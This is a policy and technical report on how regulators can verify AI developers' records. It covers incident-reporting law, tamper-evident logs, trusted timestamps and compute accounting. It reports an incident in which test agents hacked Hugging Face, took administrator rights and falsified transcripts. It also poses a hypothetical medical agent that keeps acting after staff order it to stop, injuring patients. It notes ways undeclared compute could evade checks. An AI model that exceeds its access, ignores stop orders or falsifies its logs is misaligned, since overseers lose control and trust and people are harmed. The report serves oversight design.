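SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that such an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

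Both laws define the term in the same way, and the definition is narrow. It covers:

1. tampering with or theft of the weights that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

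It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. There is no sign that it injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But someone still has to judge whether the agents were trying to get around OpenAI's controls and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the developer judges this first. By 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations affected by its models, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026). A model getting past another company's security controls is not in itself a critical safety incident under either law.

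The two states' laws require developers to retain very little. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law requires developers to keep transcripts, test logs or checkpoints.

Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these laws for failing to. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and a far smaller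 share for OpenAI. A developer that feared a lawsuit worth billions might find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to describe the incident.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped an earlier provision for third-party audits. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate addresses outside verification, but it defines a verifier as someone the developer engages.

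The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House on a nonbinding framework that includes independent audits and stronger internal oversight. Duball quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the developers still had to make the commitments more specific. He also cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of several developers. An escalated investigation could produce records for that inquiry, but it would not create a standing duty to keep them. President Trump had earlier issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws let a developer instead follow a designated federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is at least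 roughly as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

### One incident under two regimes

Suppose a model manages medicine dispensing as an agent for a hospital group with sites in California and France. In February 2027, staff order it to stop, but it keeps changing settings, and wrong doses seriously harm several patients at each site. The developer learns of this on 1 March. It is a large company that has signed the Code of Practice, and its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

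California treats this as a loss of control that caused injury, and the Code treats it as serious harm to health. Both reports are due on 16 March, but they differ considerably.

| | California | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, material showing its involvement, response so far |
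| Later reports | An amended report, if the developer chooses to file one | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report with a root-cause analysis |
| Further access | None under SB 53; the state would need a subpoena or similar power | Documents and information under Article 91, access to the model under Article 92 |
| Stays with the developer | Transcripts, instructions to the agent, monitoring alerts, staff messages, weights | The same, until the Commission asks |

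The developer could satisfy California's SB 53 by reporting, in a few truthful sentences, that the agent kept working after staff told it to stop and that patients were injured. The transcript might show that the agent had read the order and decided to ignore it, and an alert from January might show that engineers had seen the same behaviour before. The law doesn't require the developer to send either record, and it doesn't specify how long to keep them. A duty to preserve evidence for a foreseeable lawsuit may require the developer to keep them, but that is for the courts to decide.

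The Commission would learn more, because the final report has to describe the model's outputs, what led to them, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. If the January alert was a near miss, it belongs in the report. But the developer writes the analysis, and the Commission would have to know to ask for the transcript and the alert. If the model also operated in New York, the developer would have to send that state a report by 4 March with the same four items as California's.

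### Which of the five questions the duties answer

| Duty | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems (EU) | Completeness, because the Act fixes in advance the purposes the log must serve | Whether anyone removed or changed entries |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (EU) | Accuracy, because a false answer can lead to a fine | Whether the documents match the files behind them |
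| Incident reports (all three laws) | Origin and integrity of the report, because the regulator holds a dated copy | Whether the account is true and full, and which incidents went unreported |
| Evaluation by the Commission (EU) | Independent checkability of claims about the model | What the model did on a particular day in the past |
| Orders to retain data (EU) | Completeness, from the date of the order | Anything deleted earlier |
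| Published safety reports (California, New York) | Accuracy, through the ban on misleading statements | The test results and logs that the reports summarise |

None of these duties protects the integrity of the records that stay with the developer. This is the main complaint in *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on Futurium, the Commission's discussion site, whose author promotes a tool for signing logs. The post argues that even a complete, detailed and well-formatted log proves nothing to someone who doubts the company that kept it. It recommends signed, numbered entries that an outsider can check with independent software, and concludes that the Act in effect requires this even where it mentions only logs.

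The complaint is fair, but the conclusion goes beyond the text. Article 12 does not mention signatures, hashes, numbered entries or copies held by outsiders. The closest it comes is requiring "traceability" of the system's functioning, appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could try to argue that a log that can be rewritten fails this test, but the three purposes listed in the Article all concern faults in the system, not dishonesty by its developer. Article 15 does require cybersecurity, but mainly to stop unauthorised third parties from altering how the system behaves, and a developer editing its own log is not an unauthorised third party.

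Technical standards might go further than Article 12 of the Act, which requires logging but not tamper-evidence. Two drafts are relevant: ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The stated scope of ISO/IEC 24970 is the capabilities and information model needed to record events, and it does not mention proving to an outsider that the record is intact. If the final versions included tamper-evidence, they could make it common practice but not compulsory. A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but it may choose to comply in another way.

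### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Cost has been the most effective objection to these requirements. The EU justified postponing its rules partly by saying that applying them before standards were ready would significantly raise compliance costs, and it has given smaller companies simpler forms. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that pressure from the technology industry helped weaken the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. The objection has some force for a small company that would have to build a logging system before knowing what the standard will require, but much less for a company with over $500 million in revenue that has to file a four-item incident report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development, which is a reasonable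 case for starting with light duties. But the law will produce little evidence if its definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

Developers also worry that records will expose trade secrets or help attackers. The laws largely address this concern. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals. In the EU, a company under investigation can seek protection for its business secrets when others gain access to the file. These protections justify withholding a report from competitors, but not from the regulator.

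Deleting personal data to protect privacy can destroy evidence. Under Article 19, how long developers keep logs is subject to data protection law. The Digital Omnibus lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a high-risk system, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. They keep a record of why they needed the data. A verifier who later doubted the correction could read those reasons but not repeat the test on the same data.

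Developers could avoid some of this conflict by giving a regulator hashes of their test logs and transcripts on the day they create those records. This would take little effort and reveal almost nothing about the records' contents, but none of the three laws requires it.

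## Tamper-evident logs

Giving a regulator the hash of a test log works well once the log is finished, but many of the records an investigator wants are still growing. Agents add to their transcripts every second, and a company that tests models all year adds thousands of transcripts. Since about 1990, cryptographers have designed logs that accept new entries at any time and reveal changes to old ones. These designs can only detect tampering. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone who controls a machine from deleting its log. Preventing that requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a paper printout.

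### Hash chains

The simplest design is a hash chain. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash. Each hash is a link in the chain. Suppose the developer chains the 40 runs of the payment test, and run 17 is one of the six in which the agent made the forged transfer. Link 17 is H(link 16, run 17), where H is the hash function, and link 40 depends on all 40 runs. If someone deletes run 17, recomputing the chain gives a different value for every link from the 17th onward.

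Only someone who has the original links can see the difference. If the developer alone holds them, its staff can rerun the chaining program on the 34 runs they want to keep and produce a valid chain in a fraction of a second. If a regulator received link 40 on the day of the test, the developer would need to find a different set of runs that produced the same link, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. With that 32-byte link, the regulator can detect any change to the runs recorded up to that point. The developer can still change whatever it has added since it last sent a link out, which is a reason to send links often.

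Schneier and Kelsey were working on a different threat, an honest machine that an attacker takes over later. Their method, which they also describe in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), protects each entry with a secret key that changes every time:

1. The machine gives its first key to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. It writes an entry, extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code for the new link.
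3. It hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one.

Each key is a hash of the one before it. An attacker who takes over the logging machine on Tuesday cannot reverse the hash, so they cannot recover Monday's keys or forge Monday's entries. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first and check the whole log. Entries written after the takeover have no protection, because the compromised machine will record whatever the attacker wants.

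Schneier and Kelsey's method would have been useful against OpenAI's agents, which gained administrator rights over the system that stored their messages. It is much less useful against a developer, because the developer controls the machine from the first entry and its word may be the only evidence that it erased the keys. Schneier and Kelsey also note that their method is unnecessary where a reliable connection to the trusted machine is always available, since the first machine can send each entry as it writes it. Data centres have such connections, and a developer that wanted to keep the entries secret could send only the links.

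### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a chained log can require a long proof, because the proof has to run through the entries or links that follow it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one event's place in a chained log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes, while their own design needed three kilobytes. Their design uses a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

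With four records, A, B, C and D, the tree has two pairs below the root. To show that C is in the log without disclosing the other records, the developer hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The regulator hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root it received earlier. If they match, C was in the log when the developer sent the root.

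Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 records (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For the 1.2 million message-board entries that METR received from OpenAI, the proof for any one entry would need at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The regulator will also want to know that today's log still contains everything in last week's. To prove this, the developer sends a few hashes from inside the tree, from which the regulator can compute both the old root and the new one. If both are correct, the old entries are all still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a log that has grown to 1,048,576 records, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

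Tamper-evident logs need little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or about 150 million a day, and six times as many when other hardware did the signing. It is harder to ensure that somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, and that at least one auditor must be honest. Auditors also have to compare roots with each other, since a dishonest keeper could show each of them a different log.

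Their design also eases the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. A log's keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A developer that has to erase users' conversations after six months could therefore show a regulator that it had erased only those, though their contents would still be gone.

### Trusted timestamps

Somebody outside the company has to receive the roots, possibly years before any regulator takes an interest. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a service for this. The client sends the hash of a document, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the document and does not need to keep a copy of anything.

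A client could still bribe the service to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta's first remedy is to link the certificates in a chain. Each certificate includes details of the request before it, and the service tells each client who came next. To insert a certificate dated last March, a developer and the service would have to fit it between certificates that other clients already hold. A court could ask those clients to produce theirs. This check works only if enough of them have kept their certificates and are independent of the developer.

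The second remedy needs no central service. The document's hash selects, in effect at random, a set of other users who must each sign and date it. To get a false date, a cheat has to keep trying different hashes until one selects only accomplices. If a fraction *e* of users are dishonest and the hash selects *k* signers, this takes about (1/*e*)^*k* attempts on average. With one user in ten dishonest and 20 signers, that is 10^20 attempts. Even if nine in ten were dishonest, about 440 signers would make cheating equally hard.

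A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, so it is evidence against backdating. It cannot show that the record wasn't created earlier. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show this, the record has to contain something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

Haber and Stornetta's most useful idea for investigations is to stamp every document routinely on the day it is written. They imagine a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. Routine stamping happens before anyone knows which documents will matter or how they would have to be altered. They suggest hashing each document into a daily log and stamping only the log, which requires just one stamp a day and also reveals whether any document has since disappeared.

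If OpenAI had done this in July 2026, its stamps would have covered the transcripts of the attack by the night of 13 July, a week before it realised that its own agents were responsible. If the nightly log had included the agents' messages, stamps from before 6 July would also have shown how many messages OpenAI lost when it replaced its internal system, although they could not have restored the lost messages.

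### Public logs and their watchers

The largest working example of these ideas protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a file signed by a company called a certification authority to vouch for the site's identity. A careless or compromised authority can issue a certificate for the bank's address to an impostor, and the bank might never find out.

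*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs that make such certificates visible. An authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp and adds the certificate to a Merkle tree. Anyone can read the log, so the bank can check new entries for its own name, and others can request proof that no earlier entry has been changed or removed. If the log's operator cannot later show that a certificate with a signed timestamp is in the tree, the timestamp is evidence of the operator's misconduct.

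Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log, and that users have to trust the operator as a third party until other mechanisms solve this. Crosby and Wallach's advice to compare roots applies here too.

A Merkle tree alone cannot ensure that a log is complete. Certificate Transparency comes close because Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack timestamps from approved logs, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. AI test records have no equivalent check. A developer loses nothing by leaving a failed run out of the log, because nobody needs proof that the run was logged in order to use the model. There is also no outside party who knows what the log should contain and has a reason to look, as a bank does with certificates issued for its domain.

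Public logs can also be shut down. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 and moved to a cheaper design. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the cloud bill was approaching a million dollars a year and that about six months of entries filled seven to ten terabytes. Google keeps copies of many old logs, but Valsorda (2025), in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, argues that it cannot do so indefinitely and proposes depositing them with the Internet Archive. A log that held only hashes of AI records would be far smaller, about 32 gigabytes for a billion records. Even so, a developer or regulator that expects to need a proof in ten years should keep its own copy of the proof and the signed root.

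### Uses in AI

Laurie and colleagues note that their mechanism could log any kind of data, given a rule about what belongs in the log. So far, AI companies have used it mostly for software and model files.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each of a model's files, signs the list of hashes, and can enter the signature in a public log. A user who downloads the model can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed. An investigator could use the same hashes to check whether a developer released the same weights it tested, provided the test log recorded the hash of the tested model. The signature contains no information about how the developer trained the model or how the model behaves.

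Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too large for a phone. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and a phone sends a request only to a server whose chips supply a signed statement that it is running a logged version. This gives Apple a strong reason to log every version it runs. The log can help establish which software was running on a given day, but it would be of almost no use for finding out what a model told someone, because Apple designed the service to keep no user data after answering a request.

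Standards for the logs of AI agents are less advanced. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which published the Certificate Transparency standard, has a working group on public logs of signed statements about software and other products. Individuals have submitted drafts that would extend the group's design to the actions of AI agents, but anyone may submit a draft, and drafts are not binding. None of this work yet covers the transcripts and test results that California and Alabama have been trying to get from OpenAI.

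### False entries and missing entries

A tamper-evident log with a root held outside the developer shows that its entries have not changed since the developer lodged the root, but not that any entry was true. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious client can insert garbage, which the log will then preserve unchanged. That is why the falsified logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment passed the hash check, and the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified would have passed too.

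The log also does not show that every event was entered. If the payment test's software drops the six failures before it writes anything to the log, the chain has 34 links and no gap. Numbering the entries reveals a deletion only if the entry was numbered before it was deleted.

Haber and Stornetta suggest a partial remedy: make the stamping part of the event. In their example, a telephone exchange cannot connect a call until it has received linking information from the previous call. If a test system worked this way, no run could start until the previous run was in the chain, so the developer could not leave out an embarrassing run without stopping the series. But the developer writes the test system, so a verifier would need some other assurance that the rule was in force and that no second copy of the system was running without it.

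### How long signatures last

Because the AI Act has a ten-year retention rule for technical documentation and lawsuits are slow, a record may have to outlast the cryptography that protects it. Haber and Stornetta observed in 1991 that this is a bigger problem for records than for payments. Payments already made remain valid if someone breaks the method behind an electronic payment system, but if someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, every timestamp issued with it comes into question. Similarly, once people can forge signatures under a given scheme, a signature dated 2026 may have been made in 2033.

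The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on 5 December 2026 made this an immediate concern. The weaknesses their researchers found have always been present in the underlying mathematics, so they may affect signatures made long ago. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, confirmed in a statement that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but said that they pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's advice to organisations concentrates on public-key algorithms, which include digital signatures. This suggests that hash functions are not the problem, but no official has said so.

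Post-quantum signature schemes may eventually be broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, without affecting any system in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that further Anthropic research found no practical break in ML-DSA, a signature standard the US government has adopted, but that the company is somewhat less confident in the standard's mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. A cautious developer could add a second signature using SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions.

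Haber and Stornetta propose renewing timestamps as the cryptography behind them ages. Suppose a developer signs and stamps a log in 2026, and in 2028 a service stamps the log and its old certificate together using a newer method. A court in 2036 can then rely on the 2028 stamp, even if anyone can now forge a 2026 signature, because the stamp shows that the old certificate existed when forging one was still infeasible. If the old hash function is failing, the service needs a new hash of the log itself, made with a newer function, because a different file might match the old hash.

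A record's stamp has to be renewed before the algorithm behind it is broken, and outsiders may not know when that is. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the names of the algorithms in which they found weaknesses and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had good reasons, and nothing suggests that either company would misuse what it knows. But two developers whose records a court may one day examine learned of the weaknesses before the court could. A developer also has little reason to renew the stamp on a record that could be used against it.

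A regulator can avoid most of this by keeping the roots in its own files. Haber and Stornetta observe that linked timestamps fix the order of events without relying on signatures, and the same is true of a root the regulator received and filed in 2026. The regulator could check the log against that root in 2036 even if every 2026 signature scheme had been broken, as long as the hash function was still secure.

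## Compute accounting

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal a training run that the developer never entered. The chips are harder to leave out of the records, because a large run takes up most of the capacity of thousands of them for weeks.

Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as verifying how much computing a developer did and checking that its declared uses account for a high share of the total. A tax inspector does much the same when comparing a restaurant's flour purchases, enough for 500 pizzas a day, with its reported sales of 200. The comparison does not show what happened to the rest of the flour, but it gives the inspector reason to ask the owner for an explanation.

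The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a long time.
2. A verifier can find out how many of these chips the developer has.
3. From the number of chips and the time, the verifier can estimate how much work they could have done.
4. The verifier can check the uses that the developer declares.
5. Therefore a large undeclared run would leave a gap between what the chips could have done and what the declarations explain.

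### From chip inspections to chip-hour budgets

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a design that later proposals build on. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of every training run to show which run had produced those weights, and governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip. Inspectors would examine chips at random, and a hash that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared one.

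Random inspection keeps the work manageable. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and secretly uses some of them to do 10^25 operations in 30 days. At full speed this takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips for the month. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will hold at least one by the end. Inspecting one chip at random then has a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and 63 inspections a month have about a 90% chance. Shavit puts the yearly total at 771 inspections, or about 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Shavit also estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million faster chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

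These figures are slightly optimistic. Under a rule that allows runs up to a limit, a hash is evidence of a violation only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, but a verifier can compensate by setting the inspection limit at half the legal limit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting as something like a budget. Each data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart judged this difficult to do reliably against a well-resourced state, and thought most of the technology needed years of research. They added that inspectors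 with physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a device that would record compute use in hardware. It seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a small second processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and signs receipts for the data the chip has processed. By combining receipts from many devices, a developer could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations without disclosing the actual number. It could also prove that no model requiring more operations than that had ever been trained on those devices. The device would erase its signing key if anyone tampered with the enclosure.

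With receipts, the verifier would not have to estimate the chips' work from outside. But receipts cover only chips inside the enclosures, and several technical problems remain unsolved. Petrie and colleagues, who list these problems, are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Three months later, Baker and colleagues worked out how to account for the work of ordinary chips by measuring them from outside.

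### Counting the chips

The best place to start counting chips is the factory. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. At the factory, an international body could record each chip's serial number and buyer in the directory, then update the entry whenever the chip changed owners. Random inspections would check that the listed owner still had it.

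Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a verifier who watched only the largest sites could miss a run split among smaller ones.

The obvious weakness is unregistered chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker, would ship another 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024 alone. Shavit argues that older chips matter less as newer ones overtake them. In the meantime, a verifier can't expect to detect runs small enough to be done on the unregistered chips. This argument is reasonable as long as dangerous models need more computing than those chips can supply.

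A regulator investigating one company has an easier task than a state checking a rival, because the regulator can demand purchase orders, leases and electricity bills. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing to the US export-control agency twice a year. The cloud company would multiply the chips' peak speed by their utilisation (the fraction of that speed they achieve), the seconds they were active and the number of chips. It would then compare the total with the hours it had billed.

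A cloud company's bill is good evidence of compute use because the company has its own reasons to get it right. But a developer can divide its work among several cloud companies, so the proposal would probably need them to share information. A developer that owns its data centres doesn't receive a bill. Some cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they serve, which makes them less independent.

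### A worked calculation

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is Shavit's figure for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% utilisation. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they do

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

If utilisation was really 45%, the total rises to 1.17 × 10^25 operations, an increase of about 1.3 × 10^24. That increase is more than Ettinger and colleagues needed for the main training run of their 32-billion-weight model. An error of five percentage points in utilisation could therefore hide the training of an entire model, though a much smaller one than the leading developers build.

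| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.98 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100% | 2.59 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

A difference of two percentage points in utilisation determines whether this run crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25. An outside estimate is unlikely to be that precise, so a verifier cannot settle a case this close to the threshold by arithmetic. The uncertainty does not matter when a run is far enough from a threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which is impossible, the cluster could not have reached the American threshold of 10^26 in a month, and a verifier can establish this from only the number of chips and the length of the run.

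A verifier enforcing a threshold should look closely at any run whose highest plausible total crosses it, even though some of these runs will turn out to be legal. Baker and colleagues suggest a further margin, such as running each check at half the threshold, because a developer could otherwise split undeclared work between known and hidden chips and stay under the limit on each.

Utilisation is the least reliable number in the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill, although about 50% is common in training. They offer three ways to deal with this uncertainty.

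One approach is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. The cluster had 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the verifier has confirmed 1.04 × 10^25 operations of declared work and assumes 50% utilisation, the work should have taken 5.76 million chip-hours. That leaves a fifth of the cluster's time unexplained, even if the developer was honest and simply ran at 40%. If the verifier assumes 40% but the true figure is 45%, the declared work took only 6.4 million chip-hours. The developer could have used the other 800,000 for an extra 1.3 × 10^24 operations without the verifier seeing a discrepancy. The verifier therefore risks suspecting honest developers if it assumes too high a utilisation, and missing undeclared work if it assumes too low a one. Baker and colleagues lean towards a strict assumption, but would base the figure on what good engineers achieve in practice and help honest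 developers to reach it.

Another way is to measure electricity. The verifier multiplies the power the chips draw at each moment by the number of operations they get from each unit of energy, and adds up the results:

total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per unit of energy(t) dt.

The second factor is hard to determine precisely because it depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the wear on the chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its engineers noticed that speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training programs also repeat some calculations because that can be quicker than fetching a stored result. This repeated work shows up in power readings but not in a count of the operations the model strictly needed, so the verifier would have to cap how much repetition the developer may claim.

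The remaining option is for the verifier to check whether power use and data traffic during every chip-hour rise and fall as they should for the declared use. Each kind of work produces a characteristic pattern, so this check could reveal a change in method that would not show in the totals, but nobody yet knows how hard the patterns would be to imitate.

### Checking the declared uses

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it on trusted machines. Most developers also use many chips to answer customers' questions, and Baker and colleagues propose checking this work by rerunning a random sample of the questions. This requires someone to store the questions. Storage costs roughly 0.01% or less of what it costs to answer them, but customers may object, and some developers promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. The verifier could shorten the storage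 period or let large customers hold their own data. Otherwise, it would have to take the developer's word for a possibly large part of the total compute.

The chips used to train AI can also forecast the weather or simulate molecules. Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way to tell them apart. Baker and colleagues suggest moving the work to ordinary processors, inspecting its code, or designing a separate check for each type of work. They add that a major AI developer would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

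Even when the totals balance, jobs can be labeled as the wrong type of work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company record every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of work, the user and the model. The company would then publish the share of its computing that went to research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company agrees to slow down.

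A job missing from the database leaves some chip-hours unexplained. But if a research job is labeled "serving customers", the total doesn't change, and only someone who examines the job will notice. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further audits could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

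Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing between uses. Anthropic compiled the figures itself, so for now they are an unverified claim. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk staff, and have them monitor these figures. If those evaluators could also count the chips, they could verify the figures independently.

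### Measuring devices the developer does not control

Dean and Larsen's database would come from the developer's own systems, as did the logs that OpenAI gave METR. A verifier who doubts the developer will want measurements from other equipment.

Power sensors record how much electricity the chips draw over time. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, and a meter on the supply to each server can show when its chips were active. Measuring each chip separately is much harder and may require manufacturers to redesign the server. According to Baker and colleagues, how to convert power readings into operation counts and how to design suitable tamper-evident sensors are still open problems.

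In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, Anthropic's Claude model used data on power, memory, clock speed and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites this as early work and notes that such AI inspectors still need testing against people trying to mislead them.

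Network taps copy the data travelling along a cable. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces already use them; the operator of the Frankfurt exchange installed 60 devices to record its trading traffic. In an AI cluster, a tap could show whether the traffic between machines fits the declared work. By Baker and colleagues' figures, a tap on the links between servers would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, and one on the links between individual chips would fill it in about one second. The tap would therefore have to keep random samples. Nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

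Monitoring is simpler at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all data entering or leaving. The gateway sends the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the developer to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. The developer also receives a copy of every hash through a passive glass splitter, so it can confirm that the gateway is not leaking the developer's secrets.

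The gateway would solve part of the completeness problem that tamper-evident logs leave open, because it hashes everything that passes through it and the developer cannot choose what to enter. If a gateway had been at the edge of the cluster where OpenAI ran its test in July 2026, a regulator could have held hashes of the agents' traffic to Hugging Face from the moment it left, but not of any messages that stayed inside the cluster.

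The gateway is still a design. Its inventors simulated one part in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second that a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries. Other researchers have built comparable filters that keep up with such links, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that guards and inspections rule out any other route for data. Re-running a model also does not always give exactly the same output, so the verifier cannot yet account for every detail of what leaves, and the team considers this the most important gap to close.

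Cankaya's own working draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, builds a complete inspection system around such taps:

1. The taps send hashes of the traffic to the verifier, and the developer keeps the data with a list of what each part is supposed to be.
2. The verifier chooses hashes at random.
3. The developer feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
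4. At least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the work and compare results.
5. If they agree, a very short verdict leaves the building.

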